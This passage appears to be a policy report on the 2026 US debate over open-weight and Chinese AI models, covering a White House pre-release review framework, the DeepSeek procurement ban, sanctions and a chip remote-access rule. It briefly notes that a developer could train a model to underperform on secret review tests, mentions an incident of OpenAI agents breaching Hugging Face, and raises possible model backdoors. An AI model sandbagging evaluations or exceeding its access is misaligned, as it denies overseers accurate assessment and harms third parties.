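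Greg Brockman's guarded remarks of 23 July fit the same pattern, although Forlini writes that Brockman made clear he did not support a ban on Chinese models.

### Dean Ball's argument against a future dominated by open models

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House AI adviser, went much further in a personal post about K3. He wrote that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open-weight models was "full AI communism", in which the state would provide AI as "digital public infrastructure". He called this future "a dystopian hellscape".

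The phrases spread without much of the surrounding post, which thezvi reproduces. Ball praised K3 and did not think distillation explained its performance. He wrote that he might accept open models with K3's level of added risk, and that people would barely notice the danger yet. After the angry response, he said he had helped develop the administration's support for open models. He thought the most capable models were nearing the point where open release would be too dangerous, but had not reached it.

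His economic argument is that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in more powerful ones. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. The developer makes a profit of $350 million if that takes nine months, but loses $400 million if it takes four.

Stout objects that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models remain valuable and that open models will destroy the investment behind frontier ones. The example shows how both could be true, if a frontier model loses its value before it has earned back its cost. But the example depends on customers leaving as soon as a free model catches up. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI were still gaining business customers.

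Lambert agrees with Ball that open models slow progress at the frontier by reducing the leading labs' profits and making it harder for them to raise money. Unlike Ball, he welcomes this. He thinks slower progress would give society more time to deal with new abilities, and that cheap open models would spread the benefits of existing ones.

The prediction about communism is weaker. Ball reasoned that if nobody could recover the cost of training, the state would have to pay. He said supporters of open models had lobbied him, while he was in government, for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion. Foundation Capital has made a similar proposal, for $50 billion over five years. However, subsidising some models would not make the state the only provider. Nvidia and Google have commercial reasons to publish open models, and Stout points out that private companies have long paid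 for open-source software.

Ball also guessed that the administration would avoid a ban and instead have agencies issue warnings that made regulated companies nervous about Chinese models. He added that they need not be "that well justified". Critics treated his comments as OpenAI asking for protection. Mowshowitz defended them as a prediction, but he also thought they contained a subtle hint about how officials could take this approach.

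### Arguments from people who do not sell models

People with less to gain from limits have made a narrower case for them. Lambert supports open models but, like AISI, thinks it is safer if closed models have a new ability for several months before open ones match it. He thought even Mythos would have done relatively little harm if released openly in July, but he expected much stronger models to follow.

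This argument supports keeping open models slightly behind the frontier, but it gives no reason to restrict K3, which was already behind. Lambert opposed heavy regulation, partly because he expects open models to pass every important threshold eventually, regardless of the law. He feared that people would mistake a restriction for a solution and stop preparing.

Mowshowitz, who is more worried, estimated the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10 percent, and the chance that it was a serious mistake at about 2 percent. He expected an open model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year, and thought that would be far more dangerous.

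He opposed a general ban on Chinese models but wanted officials to consider keeping them out of critical infrastructure. A backdoor in a power company's software could do far more damage than one in a photo app, so it makes sense to demand more assurance there. Even the start-ups that wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick had accepted stricter rules for such uses.

Amodei's fear of foreign military power also has independent support. He quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that other powers' progress in AI was challenging America's national security advantages. The finding supports concern about Chinese AI in general, whether or not the labs publish their weights.

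### Sacks's charge against the closed labs

On 19 July, David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that critics repeated the charge when Anthropic declined to sign the letter. In August, Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

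The best evidence for the charge is reported lobbying. A source told Axios in July that leading labs or their allies regularly brought the administration ideas for banning open models. Amrith Ramkumar, a journalist interviewed in PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race*, reported that top American AI executives were asking the White House to restrict access to Chinese models.

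The New York Times later named the companies in a report that drew on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would persuade the White House and lock in their market position.

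Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to go public, which gave them a reason to worry about cheap substitutes. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He thought it was mostly about money and market power, and less about security.

OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role. Anthropic declined to comment, but in his statement Amodei had already denied that his goal was to protect American AI companies from competition. Mowshowitz also disputed the charge in July, writing that the two companies were not behind the proposed ban.

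The reports and the denials can both be accurate, because a company can lobby for sanctions on Moonshot without asking for a ban on open weights. Amodei publicly called for action against distillers, and the two companies probably sought restrictions on Chinese competitors. The evidence that they wanted to get rid of open models altogether is much weaker. OpenAI publishes an open model itself, and Anthropic's October draft would have made any model hard to block.

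### Why a commercial motive does not settle the argument

Amodei is right that nobody can recall released weights, whatever Anthropic gains from saying so, and the letter's signatories conceded the point. Padilla's judgement applies to both sides, because Nvidia and Microsoft profit from open models. The AI researcher Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) that self-interest on all sides had kept the debate shallow.

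Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a rival's model is dangerous. A company that would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous, and 80 percent of the time if it were not, then issues a warning. By Bayes' rule, the probability of danger becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53.$$

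The warning therefore gives the reader almost no information. If an independent tester would raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9. The figures are invented, but they show why a self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger, though it is not evidence of safety.

Only Anthropic holds the records behind its account of Moonshot's distillation, so its motive matters in judging that account, whereas independent scientists can examine the facts behind its argument about biology. Lambert notes that developers have an incentive to exaggerate their models' abilities and that their competitors have an incentive to exaggerate the risks, and concludes that governments need their own evaluators.

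A sincere safety policy can also help the company that proposes it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that limits on access may favour large AI companies. Tests that cost every developer the same amount are a bigger burden for small developers, which is a reason to exempt less capable models, as Amodei proposed, or to have the government pay for the tests.

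### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, the day after Amodei's statement, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

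The AI workers were worried that AI systems were increasingly doing AI research, which could speed up progress while competition made it hard for any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a week earlier had made the idea of limits more acceptable. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that companies might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

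The request does not mention open weights, and someone could consistently support both it and Nvidia's letter, because the request concerns how fast developers build more powerful models and the letter concerns whether they may publish them. But open models would make a slowdown harder to manage. In early July, the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If the closed labs had paused for six months while open developers carried on, most or all of that lead could have disappeared, along with the time it gives defenders. A pause might also slow open developers, to the extent that they learn from closed models, but counting on that would be risky.

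An agreement would therefore have to include Moonshot and other developers of open models. OpenAI partly recognised this in a company statement, saying it hoped to work on the tools with other labs and "the open-source community", under the American government's lead (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Three months later, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company was still working out whether and how to turn its proposals on pacing into legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

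## The August decision to leave open models unrestricted

While AI companies argued about limits, the White House finished a procedure for reviewing powerful new models and left open models out of it. Around the same time, officials backed away from harsher measures against Chinese developers. The New York Times attributed that retreat to protests from Silicon Valley, the most visible of which was the letter. But the letter can explain only part of the outcome, because the administration had settled some of its policy weeks earlier.

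### How the review works

Trump ordered the review on 2 June, in an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design it with AI developers. The order describes three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
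2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. The press usually described the period simply as a review before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process as authority to require a licence to publish a model.

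Officials met their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the finished framework with those companies and others, including Nvidia and Meta.

People briefed on the meetings described the framework to reporters, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the most detail. Officials limited the framework to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. They asked for models that were nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

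"Employees" would also have limited access, though it is unclear whose employees this means. Nolan (2026) took it to include the developer's own staff in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Limiting their access would burden a company that uses its unreleased models in its own work.

A developer could decline the review, but industry executives thought this would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

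### What the exemption covers

Trump's June order did not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added the distinction when they wrote the framework. According to Axios, they also included a clause saying that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models once they have been released. Three people familiar with the policy separately confirmed the exemption to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Ramkumar said the exemption covered open models made by American companies, while the Axios and Politico reports did not mention nationality.

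The clause gives open models limited protection because it governs how people should read the framework and does not restrict what officials can do under other laws. The June order's bar on licensing had the same weakness. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5.

The clause also applies only after a model's release, when a restriction would be hardest to enforce, so it gives no assurance to a developer that is about to publish a model's weights. Because the text is secret, a developer could hardly cite it against the government.

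The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*.

At the time, the government gave up little by exempting open models. British and American testers had found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, so no open model was likely to count as state of the art. But the gap was closing. Brookings' July commentary *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* suggested that a Chinese model as capable as Mythos might be "around the corner". Ten days after the White House meeting, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was reportedly much closer to the best American models.

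### The secrecy of the framework

Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Defenders of withholding it cited national security and said the document was still changing.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. He had a point. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review, but it is hard to see how anyone could misuse a description of the deadlines and security terms.

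Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation and the non-profit Protect Democracy each requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the Commerce Department on 7 August to produce the full text within 20 business days. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy entrenched the biggest labs, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

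The secrecy was a particular problem for developers of open models. Nvidia's staff attended the meetings, but officials generally left out smaller and open-source companies. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them. An exemption from review can therefore hurt a developer as well as help it. A bank, for example, might well choose a reviewed model over an open one, even if the review had tested only for hacking ability and had no bearing on the bank's own use.

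### The debate among officials

The framework was only one of the policies under discussion. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report from around the start of August, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had spent weeks debating whether to intervene much more aggressively in the market for open-weight models.

Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist of Chinese developers, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. Officials also discussed which models federal agencies could use and whether the Commerce Department should write new rules. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration set these plans aside for now and focused on making American models more competitive.

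The cloud ban could have affected the most users, since few companies own enough chips to run a model of K3's size. Its reach would have depended on the wording. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot, so a ban on dealing with Moonshot would have stopped them from offering the model lawfully. But a host can serve a permissively licensed model such as GLM-5.3 without dealing with its developer, so officials would have needed a broader rule to prevent that.

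It is unclear how close any of this came to happening. In the days after Kratsios accused Moonshot, two people familiar with the deliberations said proposals were circulating in the White House but nobody had formally asked the Commerce Department for its views. If they were right, the ideas officials abandoned were still at an early stage, which would fit the White House's statement in July that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

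American data centres were still running Chinese models in November. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the same infrastructure that secures the American advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Supporters of a cloud ban could use this argument, but if American hosts stopped serving these models, some customers would move to hosts abroad and American companies would lose that business.

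### Whether the letter changed the policy

The sequence of events matters here, because several decisions came before the letter.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary review and rules out using it for compulsory licensing |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |
| 20 July | Axios reports that officials are reviving restrictions on Chinese models |
| 21–22 July | Bessent and Kratsios say they support open models and threaten Chinese companies that copy American ones |
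| 22 July | Nearly 200 companies, mostly start-ups, write to Kratsios and Lutnick |
| 24 July | Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 others publish the letter |
| 27–31 July | Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets Trump, Bessent and Lutnick |
| 1 August | Officials complete the framework |
| 4 August | Companies learn that it exempts open models |

Trump had decided to make the review voluntary seven weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot explain that choice. It may have influenced the exemption for open models, but the public evidence doesn't show when officials added it. The draft that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw could show this. If officials had already exempted open models in a draft written before 24 July, the letter did not cause the exemption. Industry pressure would be a more likely explanation if they added it in the last week of July.

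The evidence that the letter had influence is strongest for the retreat from sanctions and a cloud ban, which the Times' sources linked to the outcry. However, the outcry included much more than the letter. Technology executives also made their case in private messages, phone calls and video conferences, and Huang put it to Trump in person. The start-ups had written earlier and more specifically. Nobody outside the White House can separate the letter's effect from the effect of these other efforts, and the Times' sources included people in the industry, who had reason to exaggerate what their campaign achieved.

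Officials might also have backed off without any campaign, for at least three reasons.

#### Earlier support for open models

The administration had backed open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and officials had stopped four measures against Chinese models before any public letter appeared. On 23 July, the day before the letter, David Sacks wrote on X that Lutnick was right and "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". Lutnick was already considering how to encourage leading American labs to release open-weight models. The next day, Axios concluded from officials' comments that the White House wanted to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China, which is roughly what it did in August.

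This is the best alternative explanation, but it is incomplete. The administration was also considering sanctions and a blacklist, so its general support for open models did not determine how it would treat Chinese ones.

#### The difficulty of enforcement

Officials may have written the clause about released models because they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. That does not explain why they exempted American open models from review before release, since Nvidia could hand over an unreleased model for 30 days as easily as OpenAI could. A review would arguably be more useful for Nvidia's model, because OpenAI can correct a dangerous closed model after launch.

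#### Xi Jinping's visit

Xi planned to visit the United States in September, and industry officials told the Times they expected no tough measures before then. The Commerce Department had already held back Entity List additions to avoid angering Beijing. The visit is therefore a good explanation for a delay in sanctions against Chinese companies, but it has no obvious connection to how the government treated Nvidia's or Reflection AI's models.

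The evidence suggests that the industry's campaign helped postpone action against Chinese developers, when diplomacy gave officials another reason to wait. The letter probably strengthened the campaign by showing how many companies supported it. There is much less reason to think it turned the administration from an opponent of open models into a supporter.

### Whether the exemption helps Chinese developers

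Critics objected that the framework burdened American closed models but not their Chinese competitors. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of Brookings pointed out that the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same. He thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said the exemption could give Chinese companies a "boost".

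If a review delayed a closed model by a full month and open developers carried on at the same pace, closed models would lose between a seventh and a quarter of the four-to-seven-month lead they had at hacking in early July. The actual loss may be smaller, because a company can do some of its launch preparations during the review, and a lab that wants to distil the new model usually has to wait for its public release.

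Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". It depends on developers wanting to be on good terms with the American government. He said officials were still negotiating separately over access to Chinese models and government purchases of them.

Hoefer is right about the exemption. If officials had included open models, Nvidia might have submitted its next one for review, but Moonshot almost certainly would not have. The exemption therefore spares American developers of open models a burden that Chinese developers would have avoided anyway. Chan's complaint applies better to the review of closed models, which would put the same burden on OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not officials exempted open ones.

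The administration could have reduced the imbalance by restricting Chinese models. Brookings warns that a ban would invite retaliation from China, which could use its control of rare earths. It would prefer American companies to build open models that match China's, and it thinks the American models would then be adopted worldwide.

### Building stronger American open models

The administration reportedly chose the same goal in August. But The Decoder's summary mentions no programme or budget for it, and the White House's next technology strategy did not single out open models. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted on 20 August that open-weight AI was not among the 15 technologies the White House had named as critical to national security. Kratsios's office also still had to produce a plan for AI. The list does not allocate money, so the omission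 does not show that officials had lost interest, but their interest alone would not give developers the resources to train models.

American open models had been falling behind Chinese ones for some time. According to the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models whose supporters include the chief executive of Hugging Face, Meta's Llama 3 was better than any Chinese open model in July 2024, but by August 2025 the three highest-ranked open models on Artificial Analysis's index were Chinese. The project also reported that more than 40 percent of the new modified language models appearing on Hugging Face each month were based on Alibaba's Qwen, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50 percent to 15 percent in about a year.

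The administration's first year of support for open models did not reverse this. Chinese models still held the top places on the index in June 2026, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was far behind K3.

The ATOM Project counted about 20 American labs releasing good open models in November 2025, roughly as many as in China, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The list included Reflection AI, which had not yet released a model. Reflection released Beam in October 2026, giving the United States another serious developer of open models. Since a large model takes months to plan and train, Reflection must have begun the work well before the August decision.

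Nvidia pursued part of the letter's programme without waiting for the government. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open security tools, grew from a handful of members to more than 230. That figure is close to the letter's 235 signatories on 2 August, so someone may have confused the two lists. Security tools help people defend their systems with existing models but do little to close the gap with K3.

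Closing it would take concentrated computing power. The ATOM Project recommends several clusters of at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a cluster of that size would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 29 days, to do 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to train a model like K3 on about 16 trillion tokens. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million and the cluster about $175 million a year. A lab needs the cluster for much longer than one run, because it also has to pay for experiments, failed attempts and the later stages of training.

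The signatories had instead asked for wider access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. The ATOM Project warns that dividing the investment among many small projects would not produce leading models. So even if the administration gave thousands of academics and start-ups time on government-funded chips, as the letter asked, American companies that wanted the best open model would still have to download a Chinese one.

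## Measures against Chinese AI companies, July to December

While the White House was exempting open models from its review, other parts of the government acted against particular Chinese companies. The first measure, an order against DeepSeek, is dated the same day as the letter but became public almost three months later.

### The DeepSeek order

On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. It disclosed the order only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The text appeared on the Federal Register's website on 19 October, and the formal notice, number 2026-21447, followed the next day.

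DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains how the law works. A council of officials from several agencies reviews a supplier and can recommend excluding it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of the government. The law is not specific to China or AI. The first order under it, in 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

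The shared date is almost certainly a coincidence. The law gives a supplier 30 days to object to a recommendation, so the council probably made its recommendation by late June, weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

#### Which products it covers

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length. Agencies had to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement immediately, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. They also had to remove the companies' products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.

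The phrase about third-party products is the part that matters most to American companies. It clearly covers a chatbot that sends questions to DeepSeek's service. On an ordinary reading, it also covers a product that runs a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. It is less clear whether it covers another company's model that was trained on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code.

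Agencies may also struggle to find these products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party uses as a major challenge to track. A vendor may have built on a merged or renamed model without knowing that it was made with DeepSeek's weights.

#### The reasons DHS gave

Most of the department's reasons concerned DeepSeek's own service. The department pointed out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the security services broad access to private companies' infrastructure. It warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts, that it may track their devices, and that prompts from government staff or vendors could give China useful intelligence. It also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

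None of that applies to a vendor that runs downloaded weights on its own American computers. The only reported reason that does apply is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A backdoor is possible in principle, but nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek planted one.

DHS therefore gave much better reasons for banning DeepSeek's app than for banning American products built on DeepSeek's weights. The wider ban is easier to defend as a matter of convenience, because an agency would find it hard to verify where every vendor runs its model and what the model can access, and the agency has other models to choose from.

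#### Exceptions

An agency can ask for an exception if it has a "compelling justification", such as harm to work critical to its mission. It must apply within 60 days of the order's issue, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides. DHS did not explain when the 60 days start. If they started on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, before the public knew about the order. If they started with the notice of 20 October, they end on 19 December.

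The order probably changed little inside the agencies. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had already banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and that the Navy had told its members not to use it. Several states had also restricted DeepSeek. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) describes one state order that stopped contractors from using it on state-owned or leased equipment. The federal order goes further because it covers what a vendor builds into its product.

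It also matches a July prediction by one of Axios' sources that the administration would rely on slower tools such as procurement rules. The start-ups that wrote to Kratsios and Lutnick had accepted stricter rules for government use, so they had little basis for objecting to this one.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect the rights of Chinese companies.

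### Sanctions over Google's trade secrets

On 19 October, the day the DeepSeek order came to light, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations for their part in the theft of AI secrets from Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened in July to sanction Chinese companies that copied American models, but these sanctions did not concern distillation, and the government did not describe any of the five as a developer of AI models.

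The case concerns Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors showed that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that in 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which promoted software to speed up machine-learning work.

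MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a programme for start-ups, gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The firm invests in many other Chinese technology start-ups, some of which may develop AI models, but the sanctions do not name them.

A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that a judge later threw out the espionage counts, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison.

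The legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and covers significant thefts of trade secrets since then. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blocked the organisations' property and prohibited all transactions with them except importing goods (*Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations*, 2026). It also issued a licence that gives people time to wind down existing dealings with some of them.

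China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's achievements in AI came from its own research and investment.

The government could in theory use the same law against Moonshot, but the case would be harder to make. Ding copied internal files, which is an ordinary kind of trade-secret theft, and the government had a jury's verdict before it imposed sanctions. Moonshot allegedly collected answers that Anthropic sells to customers, and it is unsettled whether those answers are trade secrets.

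Sanctions of this kind on Moonshot would hurt American users much more than the October ones did, because large hosts could no longer sign or pay for the agreement that Kimi K3's licence requires.

### The Entity List and the September advisory

The Commerce Department has put some Chinese model developers on its Entity List, but not the two at the centre of the July dispute. It added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, for helping to modernise China's military. DeepSeek was still not on the list in June 2026, when Reuters reported that the department was holding back a listing that other agencies had approved.

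Zhipu's case is the best available evidence of how a listing affects an open-weight model, because American companies were still using GLM more than a year after the listing. Coinbase cut its costs with GLM-5.2, Nvidia published a compressed version of it, and Hugging Face used it to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents. The listing restricts what people supply to Zhipu but does not stop them from downloading what Zhipu publishes.

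Listing DeepSeek would probably have much the same effect. Listing Moonshot could have more effect, because large hosts need an agreement with the company to offer K3, while they can offer GLM-5.2 without an agreement with Zhipu.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also issued a security advisory, which accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Bot Mutiny quotes the agencies' claim that the six had extracted "billions of tokens" from American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Officials had considered issuing a security advisory in 2025, but on a different subject.

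The earlier proposal was to warn American companies about the danger of using Chinese models. An accusation of copying gives a bank no new reason to think a Chinese model is insecure, though it may make the bank more nervous about being seen to use one. DHS's published order is based on data security and does not cite the advisory.

### Renting American chips abroad

On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a rule on the remote use of advanced American chips, which took effect three days later. The rule does not mention open weights, but it could affect future Chinese models more than any of the other measures. American law already banned selling the most advanced chips to China, though Chinese companies could rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

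The Commerce Department had a legal problem because its earlier opinions had not classed remote use of software as an export. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had sponsored a bill to give the department power over remote access. The House had passed it, but it had not become law.

The department got around this by regulating the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

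#### How much computing power is left

Power becomes "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}.$$

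That is enough to run a large model for customers but not enough to train one quickly. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 760 of them would need

$$\frac{10^{25}}{760 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 380 days, for the 10²⁵ operations that could train a model like K3 on 16 trillion tokens. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 29 days. Newer chips would not help much, because the threshold measures total performance and not the number of chips.

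A Chinese lab could try to stay under the limit by renting from several data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources over a network, as they would have to for a single large training run spread across them. Separate experiments would be easier to split between data centres.

Data centres that already provide more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users. Many sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of the risk that buyers will divert the chips. In July, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia systems in Thailand.

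In the same rule, Commerce formally removed most of the Biden administration's 2025 export rule, including its export category for AI model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced the 2025 rule, so the removal changes little in practice. It also offers limited reassurance, because Commerce restricted Claude Fable 5 in June without relying on a published rule for weights.

#### A rule written outside Commerce

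BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency does not usually announce that others wrote its rule. The week before, Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

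President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Reuters' sources had given a similar explanation for the missing Entity List additions. Diplomacy had delayed some measures against Chinese companies, but the administration issued the chip rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

The Associated Press reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on 23 November after the White House intervened, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

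#### Whether it will delay Chinese models

EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reported on 28 November that GLM-5.5, which Z.ai was due to release that month, might not appear until 2027. It added that Moonshot's major releases might come 12 months or more apart instead of about six. The article names no source for either claim.

The claimed delay to GLM-5.5 is hard to attribute to the rule. A model due in November should have finished most of its training before the rule took effect, and existing data centres had until February to get a licence. A shortage of chips to serve customers or a problem with the model itself could hold up a launch.

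The restrictions are more likely to slow Moonshot's releases if the company did depend on rented chips in Southeast Asia. The effect could be smaller if Commerce grants licences, or if Chinese labs respond by using Chinese chips and finding cheaper ways to train, which they now have more reason to do. EconoTimes points out that Nvidia would eventually lose business if Chinese labs successfully switched to Chinese chips.

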